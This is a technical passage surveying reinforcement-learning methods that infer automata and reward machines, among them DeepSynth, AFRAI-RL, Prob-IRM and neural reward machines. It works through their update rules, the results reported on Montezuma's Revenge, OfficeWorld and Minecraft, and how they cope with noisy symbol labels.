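3. The automaton follows the arrow for that label to its next state $q'$, which may be the same as $q$.
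4. DeepSynth adds the step to the buffer for $q$, draws a random batch from that buffer and uses it to update the network for $q$.
5. If the agent has produced something that the automaton doesn't cover, the synthesis algorithm extends the automaton, and each new state gets its own network and buffer.

Hasanbeig and colleagues describe the trigger for the last step in two ways. In their text, it is a label that is not yet in the automaton's alphabet, while in their pseudocode it is any new trace, which would include familiar objects in a new order. Both triggers depend on novelty and not on rewards.

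For games, each network is a deep Q-network (DQN) that takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, and outputs one value per action. The final automaton for Montezuma's Revenge has seven states, so DeepSynth trains seven networks. When the environment's state is a short list of numbers, such as a position in a grid, DeepSynth uses smaller networks and an older method, neural fitted Q-iteration (NFQ), which repeatedly refits a network to stored steps.

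Most of these networks never see a reward from the game, since the reward comes in a later stage. They learn because each network's training target depends on the network for the next automaton state. For a step from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$, the target is

$$r^T+\gamma\max_{a'}B_{q'}(s',a'),$$

where $r^T$ is the total reward for the step and $B_{q'}$ is the network for the automaton state after it. As long as the automaton stays in $q$, this is ordinary Q-learning. When the automaton moves, value passes from the later network to the earlier one.

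The step on which the agent first touches the ladder on the left moves the automaton from $q_4$ to $q_5$. Suppose that the key, which gives a reward of 100, is 50 steps away at the start of this step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Hasanbeig and colleagues use, the key is then worth $100\times0.99^{50}\approx60.5$. The network for $q_4$ could not learn this value from its own data, because its buffer contains no step that reaches the key. But once the network for $q_5$ has learned the value of the new image, which is 49 steps from the key, it outputs $100\times0.99^{49}\approx61.1$. The target for $q_4$ is therefore $0.99\times61.1\approx60.5$, plus any bonus for the step.

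Learning therefore runs backwards from the reward. The NFQ version of *DeepSynth* (2019) follows this order explicitly, training the networks for accepting states first and the one for the initial state last in each round. In one of the Minecraft tasks, the network for the last stage converged before those for the earlier stages.

A single network could instead take the automaton state as an additional input. Hasanbeig and colleagues tried this with the state written as an integer and as a one-hot code (a row of zeros with a single 1), and report poor performance with both. They suspect that such codes impose a ranking on the automaton states. This is plausible for integers, which place state 2 between states 1 and 3, but not for one-hot codes, which are all equally far apart, so it remains unclear why one-hot codes performed poorly. Separate networks also have a drawback, because what one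 of them learns about climbing ladders or recognising the character doesn't carry over to the others.

### A bonus for new stages

Passing value backwards only helps after the agent has found a reward. To get it there, DeepSynth adds a bonus to the reward from the game:

$$r^T=\hat r+\mu r_i,$$

where $\hat r$ is the game's own reward and $\mu$ is a positive weight. The intrinsic reward $r_i$ equals a positive constant $\eta$ when a step takes the automaton to a state it has not yet visited in the current episode, and 0 otherwise. The constant must be smaller than the reward for the task. Because the list of visited states starts afresh with every episode, the agent earns the bonus for the first ladder each time it plays, not just the first time it ever gets there.

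Until the agent finds the key, these bonuses are its only reward, and it collects the most by passing through as many stages as possible. This brings the agent to the edge of what the automaton covers, where random moves have the best chance of reaching something new. Once the key has a value of 60 or so, a bonus of 1 or 2 hardly matters.

*DeepSynth* makes the stronger claim that the bonus cannot change which policies are optimal. (The 2019 version gives the bonus for each new label in an episode, while the 2024 version gives it for each new automaton state.) Its proof relies on a 1999 reward-shaping theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed that adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any function $\Phi$ of the state. The agent gains reward on entering a state with high $\Phi$ and loses it on leaving, so the additions cancel out along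 any path.

DeepSynth's bonus doesn't fit this pattern. In the proof, $\Phi$ is high for a state whose label has not yet appeared in the episode. But the label appears as soon as the agent arrives, so $\Phi$ drops to zero and the bonus is never subtracted later. The bonus can therefore change the optimal policy. Suppose the direct route to the key takes 50 steps and has a value of 60.5. A second route takes 52 steps but touches one more object after ten steps, which earns a bonus of 2. Its value is $100\times0.99^{52}+2\times0.99^{10}\approx61.1$, so the longer route becomes optimal.

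A second problem also affects the 2024 version. Whether a step earns the bonus depends on which automaton states the agent has already visited, and the current automaton state doesn't always determine this. In the four-state machine for wood and grass, an agent in state W that collects grass moves to state G. It earns a bonus if it came to W straight from the start, but not if it came through G. The same step in the same product state can therefore earn different rewards, which the product was meant to prevent.

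Neither problem is likely to matter much when the bonus is small. In 2024, Hasanbeig and colleagues omit the theorem and argue instead that the game's reward outweighs the bonus, so the agent can abandon detours. Their agent did find a shortcut in Montezuma's Revenge, jumping directly to the rope even though skipping the middle ladder meant losing the bonus for it.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The experiment covers only the first room of the game, up to the opening of a door. Hasanbeig and colleagues averaged five runs and compared DeepSynth with six other methods:

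| Method | When it opens a door |
|---|---|
| DeepSynth | about 300,000 steps |
| h-DQN (hierarchical DQN with an intrinsic reward) | 2 million steps |
| FeUdal (a hierarchical network) | 100 million steps |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 200 million steps |
| DQN | learning curve stays flat |
| Option-Critic (learns its own options) | learning curve stays flat |
| Learning Reward Machines (LRM), by Toro Icarte and colleagues | learning curve stays flat |
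| DeepSynth without the bonus ($\mu=0$) | learning curve stays flat |

Hasanbeig and colleagues list 300,000 in a column for episodes, but the figure almost certainly counts steps. The published learning curves end at 300,000 steps, and the agent's exploration rate reaches its final value after 150,000 frames, halfway through such a run. If episodes lasted even fifty steps each, 300,000 of them would take 15 million steps. DeepSynth would then have needed far more steps than h-DQN, which would contradict the claim that it is more efficient.

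They describe the gain as two orders of magnitude. This is right for FeUdal and the LSTM, which needed over 300 and over 600 times as many steps, but the closest competitor, h-DQN, needed about seven times as many.

The most informative result is that the agent without the bonus never reached the key, even though it had the same labels and the same separate networks. An automaton that serves only as a memory is not enough in this game. LRM's failure, which Hasanbeig and colleagues also attribute to the lack of an intrinsic reward, supports this conclusion. But they did not test the bonus without the automaton, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the automaton. It would be easy to give the 2019 version of the bonus to an ordinary DQN, because that version depends only on which labels have appeared in the episode.

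It is also unclear how much the game tests memory. *DeepSynth* cites it as an example of a non-Markovian reward. By 2024, Hasanbeig and colleagues considered the question open, because the emulator's internal state is hidden. The game is hard mainly because rewards are rare, which would also be a problem for an agent with perfect memory.

A stronger result on Montezuma's Revenge already existed when DeepSynth's appeared. The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* (2018) reported that researchers at Uber AI Labs claimed to have fully solved the game. Hasanbeig and colleagues mention the Uber system, Go-Explore, and call it computationally heavy and sample-inefficient. DeepSynth's achievement was to learn one room from relatively little experience, using labels for the objects in it.

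### Learning speed in smaller environments

Hasanbeig and colleagues also compared DeepSynth with DQN on 22 smaller benchmarks. Seven are crafting tasks in a simple grid version of Minecraft with 100 cells, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence. In two tasks, a Mars rover moves through a continuous space. The frozen-lake tasks take place on slippery grids with unsafe regions. The numbers are averages over ten runs:

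| Task | States in the true task automaton | Episodes, DeepSynth | Episodes, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft 1: wood, craft table | 3 | 25 | 40 |
| Minecraft 2: grass, craft table | 3 | 30 | 45 |
| Minecraft 3: wood, grass, iron, craft table | 5 | 40 | timed out |
| Minecraft 4: wood, smith table | 3 | 30 | 50 |
| Minecraft 5: grass, smith table | 3 | 20 | 35 |
| Minecraft 6: iron, wood, smith table | 4 | 40 | timed out |
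| Minecraft 7: wood, iron, craft table, gold | 5 | 70 | timed out |
| Mars rover 1 | 3 | 40 | 50 |
| Mars rover 2 | 4 | 40 | timed out |
| Frozen lake 1, 2, 3: reach one region | 3 | 100, 150, 150 | 120, 150, 150 |
| Frozen lake 4, 5, 6: visit four regions in order | 6 | 300, 400, 450 | timed out |

The Minecraft sequences come from Hasanbeig and colleagues' table of tasks. Their text at one point describes Task 1 as wood, grass, craft table and Task 4 as grass, wood, iron, smith table, but this must be a mistake, because those sequences would need automata with four and five states and the results list three for each. Elsewhere they write that the agent is rewarded in Task 1 when it brings wood to the craft table.

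Across all 23 benchmarks, including Montezuma's Revenge, DQN converged on the twelve whose true automaton has at most three states and timed out on the eleven with four or more. DeepSynth was faster than DQN on six of the twelve. Its advantage is therefore almost entirely on tasks with longer sequences.

The theory of the product predicts roughly this, because DQN's only input in Minecraft is the agent's position. For a sequence of two objects, there is often a route that never requires different actions in the same cell. With more objects to visit, the agent is more likely to cross its own path, and the learned values become less reliable even where a suitable route exists. The timeouts therefore mostly show that a learner without memory does badly on tasks that require it.

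Hasanbeig and colleagues found a similar gap with fixed data. When they trained DeepSynth and plain NFQ on the same 4,500 stored steps from Task 1, only DeepSynth converged. In Task 3, DeepSynth needed 6,000 steps, while NFQ failed even with 60,000. Plain DQN learned Task 1 when it could collect its own experience, so in this simpler task the automaton mainly helped the agent learn from less data.

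In the frozen-lake tasks with four regions, the largest grid has over thirteen times as many cells as the smallest, but DeepSynth needed only one and a half times as many episodes on it. This comparison may overstate how well DeepSynth scales, because it counts episodes rather than steps, and episodes can last longer on a larger grid.

### Labels as an unequal advantage

On every step in Montezuma's Revenge, DeepSynth receives information about which of a handful of named objects the character is touching, while DQN receives only pixels. Choosing the objects also requires some knowledge of the game. For example, Hasanbeig and colleagues left out the skull because touching it ends the run and therefore doesn't help exploration.

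They acknowledge the gap and propose, as future work, giving DQN the detected objects and their positions as additional input. This comparison would show how much the labels contribute by themselves, but DQN would still have no memory. In OfficeWorld, the label at (4,6) is empty both before and after the agent gets coffee, so the current label adds no information at the one place where the agent needs it. A fair comparison needs a baseline that has the labels and some way to remember them, such as a recurrent network. The next section describes one.

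Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested the opposite combination, memory without labels, in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*. One of their baselines was PPO2, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with a history of the agent's past states added to its input. It did not converge to an optimal policy on any of their five tasks, while their own method, which infers an automaton from labels, converged on all of them. So, at least within the training time they allowed, access to the past was not enough when the agent had to learn for itself which parts mattered.

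### Relearning from counterexamples

Methods that use rewards instead revise the automaton when they find a counterexample, a trace whose rewards differ from those the current machine predicts. Joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), the 2019 method by Xu, Gavran and colleagues, works this way. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues sort traces by outcome, so their counterexample is a trace that ends in the wrong kind of automaton state, such as a goal trace that doesn't end in the accepting state.

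The Coffee task illustrates the difference from DeepSynth. When the agent first enters the mail room and gets no reward, DeepSynth extends its automaton because the label is new. A reward-based method keeps its reward machine if the machine predicted a reward of 0. Suppose instead that the current machine gives a reward for any visit to the office, and the agent arrives there without coffee. The missing reward is a counterexample, so a reward-based method learns a new machine that corrects this mistake about what the task requires. DeepSynth leaves its automaton unchanged if it already accepts that trace.

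The trigger also affects whether a method keeps its networks. DeepSynth's automaton only grows, so each old state keeps its network, though the network may need further training because a step that used to leave the automaton in the same state may now lead to a new one. In LRM, a revised machine may have little in common with the previous one, and Hasanbeig and colleagues report that LRM discards its networks and trains new ones after every change.

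Discarding the learned values is wasteful but has some justification. In the task of bringing both wood and grass to the table, the three-state machine has one state for "one material collected". A later counterexample splits this state into "wood only" and "grass only". The values learned for the old state mix the two, and in some cells the highest-valued move is right for one and wrong for the other.

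AFRAI-RL, a 2020 method by Xu and colleagues, actively searches for the traces it needs. It is based on L*, with the reinforcement learner taking the teacher's place. To answer a membership query about a sequence of labels and rewards, AFRAI-RL builds a temporary machine that gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it produces the next label in the sequence. The agent then has up to 500 episodes to produce the whole sequence. If it fails, the answer is provisionally "no", but AFRAI-RL records the query and changes the answer if the sequence turns up later.

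For an equivalence query, the agent trains with the current machine and the environment's real rewards until it finds a counterexample. If the machine is correct, the agent never finds one and continues training. AFRAI-RL keeps two tables of Q-values, one for pursuing queries and one for the task. Its pseudocode passes both tables from round to round but doesn't specify how the entries for old machine states relate to the states of a new machine.

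A machine that predicts rewards can also give the reward that a step would have earned in a different machine state. When the agent walks into the office without coffee, for example, the machine also gives the reward for doing so with coffee. AFRAI-RL uses these rewards to update the Q-values for every machine state after each step. DeepSynth's automaton contains no rewards, so each step trains only the network for the automaton state the agent was in.

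Xu and colleagues tested AFRAI-RL in OfficeWorld and in a Minecraft grid of 21 by 21 cells, where moves sometimes slip sideways, with ten runs per task:

| Task | Training steps allowed | AFRAI-RL converges after | JIRP converges after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1: visit a, b, a, c | 1 million | 0.2 million | does not converge |
| Office 2: visit b, c, a, then repeat | 2 million | 1.8 million | does not converge |
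| Office 3: visit c, b, a, b, c, a | 6 million | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
| Hammer: string, stone, iron, stone, workbench | 400,000 | 190,000 | does not converge |
| Spear: string, stone, wood, string, workbench | 250,000 | 170,000 | does not converge |

LRM and PPO2 did not converge on any of these tasks. Some of the failures may only reflect the time limits. JIRP, for instance, learned the longest office task when it had six million steps but failed on a shorter one with one million.

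Xu and colleagues write that AFRAI-RL is at worst 88.8% faster than any baseline. A baseline converged only on the third task, where AFRAI-RL needed 4.0 million steps and JIRP needed 4.5 million. AFRAI-RL took 89% as many steps, so it was about 11% faster. They also argue that AFRAI-RL must outperform several other methods, including a deep RL method, because JIRP outperformed them in earlier case studies. That doesn't follow, since the earlier results came from different tasks.

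### What the convergence proofs assume

Xu and colleagues prove that AFRAI-RL almost surely converges to an optimal policy in the limit, provided that each episode has at least

$$2^{|M|+1}(|A|+1)-1$$

steps, where $|M|$ is the number of environment states and $|A|$ the number of states in the true machine. The length ensures that the agent can produce every label sequence it needs to tell the true machine from its rivals. For OfficeWorld, with 108 cells, and the four-state Coffee machine, it comes to about $3\times10^{33}$ steps. In their experiments, episodes lasted between 200 and 800 steps. The theorem establishes that the method isn't wrong in principle, but it says nothing about a run that anyone could carry out.

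The proof also requires finitely many environment states with a table entry for each, exploration that never stops, correct labels, and rewards that are always the same for the same sequence of labels. Xu and colleagues leave incorrect labels to future work. Even when all these conditions hold, the machine is guaranteed to be correct only on label sequences that the environment can produce, as with JIRP.

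A weaker guarantee holds without a minimum episode length. With a fixed limit on the number of states and a fixed set of labels, there are only finitely many automata. If a learner keeps all its counterexamples and always returns an automaton consistent with them, it can revise its automaton only finitely many times, because each counterexample permanently rules out the current one. This holds for both SAT-based reward machines and the rules of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, as long as some automaton within the limit fits all the data. But there can be an enormous number of automata to rule out. Four states and five labels already allow $4^{20}$ transition functions, about a trillion. The revisions may also stop at a wrong automaton if the agent's policy has settled into a routine that never exposes the error.

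None of these arguments applies to the policy once neural networks replace the table. DeepSynth's only guarantee is about the automaton, and the evidence that the networks then learn a good policy is experimental.

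## Where the symbols come from and what happens when they are wrong

The methods described so far receive their propositions ready-made. DeepSynth starts each Minecraft task with six propositions: wood, grass, iron, craft table, smith table and gold. For Montezuma's Revenge, Hasanbeig and colleagues assumed that an off-the-shelf vision system could pick out the objects on the screen. They then removed the skull from the list by hand, along with the character, which is part of every contact the labels record.

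### What the vocabulary decides

An automaton can distinguish two walks only if their labels differ. Without the proposition for the coffee machine in OfficeWorld, a walk that picks up coffee can have the same trace as one that doesn't. The first earns a reward of 1 at the office and the second earns 0, so no reward machine can reproduce both rewards, however many traces the agent collects. Without the proposition for decorations, a walk that has just failed can have the same trace as one that is still going. Dropping the propositions for the mail room and the four lettered locations does no harm in the Coffee task, but only someone who knows the task can tell which propositions are safe to drop.

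Unnecessary propositions also cause problems, because DeepSynth can turn irrelevant objects into stages of the task. In five of the seven Minecraft tasks, the inferred automaton is larger than the true one. The first task needs three states (wood, then craft table), but the inferred automaton has six, with transitions for grass, iron and the smith table.

The list of objects matters even more in Montezuma's Revenge. After the editing, six remain: three ladders, a rope, a key and a door. The final automaton has seven states, one for the start and one for each object. The stages therefore came from the designers' list, and only the transitions between them were inferred. Those transitions include a discovery, the shortcut to the rope. But the agent did not learn for itself that ladders matter and the skull doesn't. If the designers had also left out the ladder on the left, the automaton would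 have lost the last stage before the key and its bonus.

People also supply the names. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that the algorithm would work just as well with identifiers such as "obj1" and "obj2". The automaton would have the same structure, but a reader would need a key to interpret it.

### Labels that contradict the reward

A good vocabulary also needs a labelling function that applies it correctly. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two rows of five cells. The coffee is in the second cell of the top row, the office is in the fourth cell of the bottom row, and two cells of the bottom row contain obstacles. The agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without touching an obstacle.

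Suppose that faulty sensors report an obstacle at the coffee machine and a second office directly above the real one. An agent that collects the coffee, walks along the top row and steps down into the office then has the trace

$$\langle\{\},\{c,X\},\{\},\{o\},\{o\}\rangle,$$

where $X$ stands for an obstacle. The correct reward machine goes to its failure state at the second label, although the agent has succeeded. Inferring a new machine from these labels doesn't help either. If the agent stays put when it walks into a wall, as in OfficeWorld, it can bump into the wall in the false office and produce exactly the same trace without earning anything. Verginis and colleagues conclude that no reward machine fits the reward under these labels.

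In this example the errors are permanent. When errors are random, the same walk produces different traces on different days, and an exact method adds states to fit the noise.

### From sensor readings to beliefs

Parac and colleagues developed Prob-IRM to handle random errors. It extends the rule-learning method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues by replacing each true-or-false proposition with a probability. Each proposition has a sensor, whose sensitivity is the probability that it fires when the proposition is true and whose specificity is the probability that it doesn't fire when the proposition is false. Bayes' rule combines these with the prior, which is how often the proposition is true in general, to give the probability that the proposition is true after a sensor reading.

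Their worked example uses the Coffee task. Two of the 108 cells contain coffee machines, so the prior is $2/108$, and the sensor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99. If the sensor fires, the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is

$$\frac{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}}{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}+0.01\times\frac{106}{108}}\approx0.65.$$

The sensor is right 99% of the time, but about one in three of its alarms is false because the agent spends much more time away from coffee machines than at them. For the single office cell, the same calculation gives a 0.48 probability that an alarm is correct.

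Since the labels are uncertain, so is the state of the reward machine. Prob-IRM keeps a belief $\tilde u_t$, a probability for each machine state, and updates it after every step:

$$\tilde u_{t+1}(u)=\sum_{u',L}P(L)\,\tilde u_t(u')\,\mathbf 1[\delta(u',L)=u].$$

The sum runs over each state $u'$ the machine might have been in and each label $L$ that might have been true. The last factor is 1 if $L$ takes the machine from $u'$ to $u$, and 0 otherwise.

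Take the agent that starts in cell (4,6) and moves left to the coffee machine. At the start no sensor fires, and the belief is 0.9998 for $u_0$ (no coffee yet) and 0.0002 for $u_1$ (has coffee). After the move, the coffee sensor fires, so coffee has a probability of 0.6513 and the office a probability of 0.0001. The new beliefs are:

- for $u_0$, the old belief times the chance that the alarm was false, $0.9998\times(1-0.6513)\approx0.3486$;
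- for $u_1$, the chance that the agent has just picked up coffee plus the chance that it already had some, $0.9998\times0.6513\times0.9999+0.0002\times0.9999\approx0.6513$;
- for $u_A$ (delivered), the chance that the cell is both coffee machine and office, about 0.0001.

If the agent then walks to the office and that sensor fires too, the belief in success rises only to about $0.65\times0.48\approx0.31$.

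A neural network trained with PPO chooses the actions. Its inputs are the environment state and the whole belief, so it can learn to act differently when the belief is split over whether the agent has the coffee. The reward for each step is the increase in the belief in $u_A$ minus the increase in the belief in $u_R$. Prob-IRM also adds a shaping reward for moving closer to the accepting state. Unlike DeepSynth's bonus, this shaping reward has the difference form that the theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell requires.

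### Learning a machine from uncertain traces

The rule learner, ILASP, needs traces in which each proposition is either true or false at each step. Prob-IRM therefore makes ten copies of each uncertain trace and, in each copy, randomly sets each proposition to true or false at each step according to its probability. It then deletes empty labels and consecutive repetitions and merges identical copies. If a detection of coffee has a probability of 0.9 and the office sensor is perfect, then before merging, about nine copies of a successful walk read "coffee, office" and one reads only "office".

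Every distinct trace becomes an example with a penalty, which applies if the learned machine gives that trace the wrong outcome. ILASP searches for the machine with the lowest total of rule length and penalties. In the coffee example, "coffee, office" has about nine times the penalty of the stray "office". A machine that accepts any visit to the office would classify both correctly, but would incur penalties for all the walks in which the agent visited the office without coffee and the episode continued. Ignoring the stray example therefore gives a lower total.

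The penalty has two further ingredients:

$$w_c\,(k_{\text{traces}}+0.25\,k_{\text{machine}}).$$

The factor $w_c$ is one divided by the number of examples with the same outcome. It corrects for the scarcity of successes early in training, when a random agent steps on decorations far more often than it delivers coffee. Without it, the first machine that Prob-IRM learned for the Coffee task represented only ways to fail. The counts $k$ are the number of times the example appeared among the sampled copies and among artificial traces that Prob-IRM generates from its current machine. The artificial traces preserve information about failures and alternative routes, which become rare in the agent's experience once it is trained and follows one good route. Otherwise, a learner that discounts rare traces might mistake them for noise.

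When examples are noisy, searching for the smallest machine by adding one state at a time until everything fits would stop too early, because a small machine can always "fit" by ignoring examples. Prob-IRM instead gives ILASP ten states from the beginning and penalizes each rule to keep the machine small.

### Deciding when to relearn

One contradictory trace is enough to reject a machine when labels are exact, but noisy sensors can produce a contradiction even when the machine is correct. Prob-IRM instead compares its belief at the end of each episode with the actual outcome. Parac and colleagues assume this outcome is always known with certainty, on the grounds that a supervisor, such as a person, can tell whether the task is complete.

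The measure is cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the belief in the outcome that occurred. If the agent succeeds after assigning success a belief of 0.9, the error is about 0.11. At a belief of 0.31, as in the coffee walk above, it is about 1.2. Prob-IRM learns a new machine when the average error since the last revision exceeds 0.6, equivalent to a belief of about 0.55 in the outcome that occurred.

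The coffee walk shows that a correct machine can have a large error when the sensors are poor. Adopting a new machine restarts policy training from scratch, so Prob-IRM has two safeguards against needless revisions. It waits for a minimum number of episodes after each revision, and it adopts a new machine only if ILASP scores it better than the current one. With these safeguards, performance on a task with coffee and mail hardly changed when Parac and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 2.

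The original method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues provably settles on a machine after finitely many revisions, but Prob-IRM lacks this guarantee. Suppose that visiting either A or B completes a task, and that adding a rule for a second arrow is penalized more than ignoring the rarer example. Prob-IRM can then learn a machine that accepts only A, switch to one that accepts only B as examples of B accumulate, and later switch back. Parac and colleagues constructed such a cycle and calculated that each switch requires more evidence than the one before. Reaching the hundredth switch would take about 500 million new traces, so the cycle is unlikely to matter in practice.

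### Results with noisy sensors

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on randomly generated OfficeWorld maps and in WaterWorld, where the agent is a ball among twelve moving balls of six colours. The agent has to touch balls of certain colours in a given order, and it observes positions and velocities rather than grid cells.

The experiments measure noise by "sensor confidence", the probability that a detection is correct, and use levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A sensor's confidence can be much lower than the proportion of steps on which it is right. With the prior from the worked example, a coffee sensor must be right on about 99.5% of steps to have a confidence of 0.8. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event is noisy. If either coffee or mail can come first, both of their sensors are noisy.

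They compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives. The first has a correct handcrafted machine and keeps a belief over its states. The second, the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, treats every sensor reading as correct. The third is a recurrent policy, a PPO agent with an LSTM, which receives the noisy label probabilities along with its observations. The DeepSynth experiments lacked a recurrent baseline.

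| Task | Prob-IRM | Learner that ignores noise | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | matches the handcrafted machine at all levels, but learns more slowly | good at 1.0, much worse with noise | never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail, then office | comparable to the handcrafted machine at all levels | good at 1.0, worse still with noise | fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | good at 1.0, does not converge with noise | fails |
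| Red, green, blue in order | close to the handcrafted machine at all levels | good at 1.0, much worse with noise | converges much more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | matches the handcrafted machine | worse with noise | slower, but eventually succeeds |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | succeeds at all levels | fails even at 1.0 | makes no progress |

The benefit of allowing for noise is clearest in OfficeWorld, where the older learner does well with perfect sensors and badly with noisy ones. The older learner also fails on the four-colour task, but for a different reason. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had solved that task with the same method. Parac and colleagues attribute the difference to their own parallel training, which gives the learner so many contradictory traces at once that it runs out of time.

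The recurrent policy fails in OfficeWorld even when every label is correct. Labels and a general-purpose memory were not enough there, which supports the case for an explicit machine more directly than DeepSynth's comparison with DQN. In WaterWorld, however, the same kind of network learned two of the three tasks, so an explicit machine makes learning possible in some tasks but only speeds it up in others. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the methods with machines receive shaping rewards and the LSTM had 32 units, the largest size that Parac and colleagues tried. Shaping probably explains little of the gap in the Coffee task, since Prob-IRM reached a similar final performance without it.

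A machine that describes the task correctly is not always the best one for an agent with faulty sensors. When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy in the Coffee task, Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine. The handcrafted machine has a transition from $u_0$ straight to success for a cell that is both coffee machine and office. The agent never triggers this transition with perfect sensors, but with noisy ones there is a small probability at every step that both propositions are true, so the belief in success grows until it ends the episode too early. The learned machine accumulates this false belief more slowly.

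Another experiment replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and reflect both misses and false alarms, averaged 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Prob-IRM performed only slightly worse than the handcrafted machine, but neither reached optimal performance. With detectors of this quality, knowing the correct machine in advance would not have been enough for the agent to perform optimally.

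Rounding the probabilities works in some cases. At a confidence of 0.8, counting a proposition as true above 0.7 gave good results, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection and left nothing to learn from. Using beliefs avoids choosing a cut-off, but the belief update treats each reading as independent. If the agent in the worked example stays at the coffee machine for two more steps and gets the same reading each time, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect of this in their experiments.

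### Why long tasks fail

Parac and colleagues tested the limits of the method on tasks of increasing length, with sensors at 80% confidence. Agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, but their performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five.

They attribute this to a shortage of clean goal traces. If the coin toss keeps each required detection with a probability of 0.8, a copy of a successful episode contains all $n$ of them with a probability of $0.8^n$, which is 51% for three locations, 41% for four and 33% for five. This decline looks too gentle to cause a sharp drop by itself, but false alarms add to it. A longer task takes more steps, each step can produce a false alarm, and the coin toss removes each false alarm with a probability of only 0.2. The chance of a clean copy therefore shrinks exponentially with the length of the episode as well. There are also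 fewer successful episodes to copy, because an untrained agent completes longer sequences less often.

Noise also slows the search for a machine because it creates more distinct examples and more conflicts between them. In the Coffee task, ILASP used less than 0.01% of the total running time at every noise level. In the task with four lettered locations, it averaged 0.2% with perfect sensors and 27% at a confidence of 0.8, with a maximum of 75%.

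### Learning what the symbols mean

Prob-IRM never improves its sensors, whereas Verginis and colleagues correct the labels while learning the machine. Their agent stores the probability that each proposition is true in each cell and updates it with each new sensor reading. If a cell starts at 0.5 and the sensor is right 80% of the time, one positive reading raises the probability to 0.8, and three in a row raise it to about 0.98. Repeated readings help because they concern a fixed fact about the cell, provided that their errors are independent.

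The agent counts a proposition as true in a cell if its probability is at least 0.5, and infers a reward machine from the resulting labels using a version of JIRP. It stores these labels and restarts the inference when its current estimate differs too much from them, because the old traces would now be labeled differently.

Verginis and colleagues prove that the machine eventually becomes equivalent to the true one and that the policy learns to accomplish the task. Like JIRP's proof, theirs assumes long enough episodes. It also assumes that from some point on the estimated labels are more likely right than wrong. The method converged better in their experiments than a version that never updates its labels, but it still needs the list of propositions and a model of the sensors' errors. It also relies on returning to the same states, which Parac and colleagues note makes it hard to use in continuous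 environments such as WaterWorld, where the agent may never be in exactly the same state twice.

A neural network can label states that it has never seen before, if something tells it what the symbols mean. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) combines a probabilistic reward machine with a symbol-grounding function, which assigns each raw state a probability for every symbol. Grounding is the link between a symbol and the observations it stands for. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, use a similar construction to train the grounding through an automaton that they already have. They write the automaton as one matrix $\mathcal T[\sigma]$ for each symbol $\sigma$, with a 1 wherever that symbol leads from one state to another. If the network gives symbol $\sigma$ the probability $p_t(\sigma)$ at step $t$, the probabilities of the automaton states change as follows:

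$$\tilde q_t=\sum_\sigma p_t(\sigma)\,\tilde q_{t-1}\,\mathcal T[\sigma].$$

This is the same belief update as in Prob-IRM, but DeepDFA trains the sensors and keeps the machine fixed, whereas Prob-IRM learns the machine using fixed sensors. Every operation is differentiable, so an error in the predicted reward can be backpropagated through the matrices to train the network that classifies the images.

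For example, suppose the network assigns a picture of a coffee machine a probability of 0.6 for "coffee" and a later picture of the office a probability of 0.5 for "office". The automaton then predicts a 0.3 probability of success. If the episode ends in a reward, training raises both probabilities, although neither picture is labeled. If there is no reward, training lowers both, even if only one was wrong, and it takes many different episodes to determine which one.

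With this method, a network can learn only the distinctions that affect the reward. In one example task from Umili and colleagues, the agent must visit a pickaxe and a gem in either order and then go to a door, while avoiding lava. The automaton stays the same if the pickaxe and the gem swap names, so a network that consistently confuses them still predicts every reward correctly. The agent would do just as well, but anyone who read the network's output would be misled. Rare rewards also make learning harder, because an agent that has never succeeded gets little information about its symbols. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) lists this as a known problem of neural reward machines, which it uses to learn a labelling function for many tasks.

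Having the correct automaton in advance is a strong assumption, because finding it is the aim of task inference. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) belongs to a line of work that tries to learn the automaton as well as the symbols, which raises the question of how much the data can determine when neither is fixed.

Krug and Neider (2026) do without a labelling function in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*. The arrows of their machines carry formulas over the observation itself, so an arrow might require particular coordinates where the Coffee machine requires $c$. They report the same results as existing reward-machine methods, without having to write a labelling function by hand for each environment and task. The approach suits observations made up of meaningful numbers, since a reader would probably learn very little from a formula over the pixels of a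 game screen.

### Symbols and machines from foundation models

Large language models are another source of symbols, since they already associate words such as "key" and "left" with their usual meanings, but a task may need a different meaning. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Atari game Kangaroo, where "left of the ladder" is useful only if the character is also on the same platform. In Skiing, "left of the flags" has to refer to the midpoint between two flags.

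GRAIL prompts a language model for a generic version of each concept and uses it as a weak training signal. The agent adjusts the concept to increase its reward, while an extra term in the training objective penalises departures from the generic version. If this penalty is too strong, the agent can't adapt the concept to the game, and if it is too weak, the concept may lose its meaning. Shindo and colleagues warn that people often cannot interpret concepts trained on reward alone. GRAIL's policies combine logical rules with a neural network and don't use automata, but the same trade-off applies to any proposition that an agent learns from reward.

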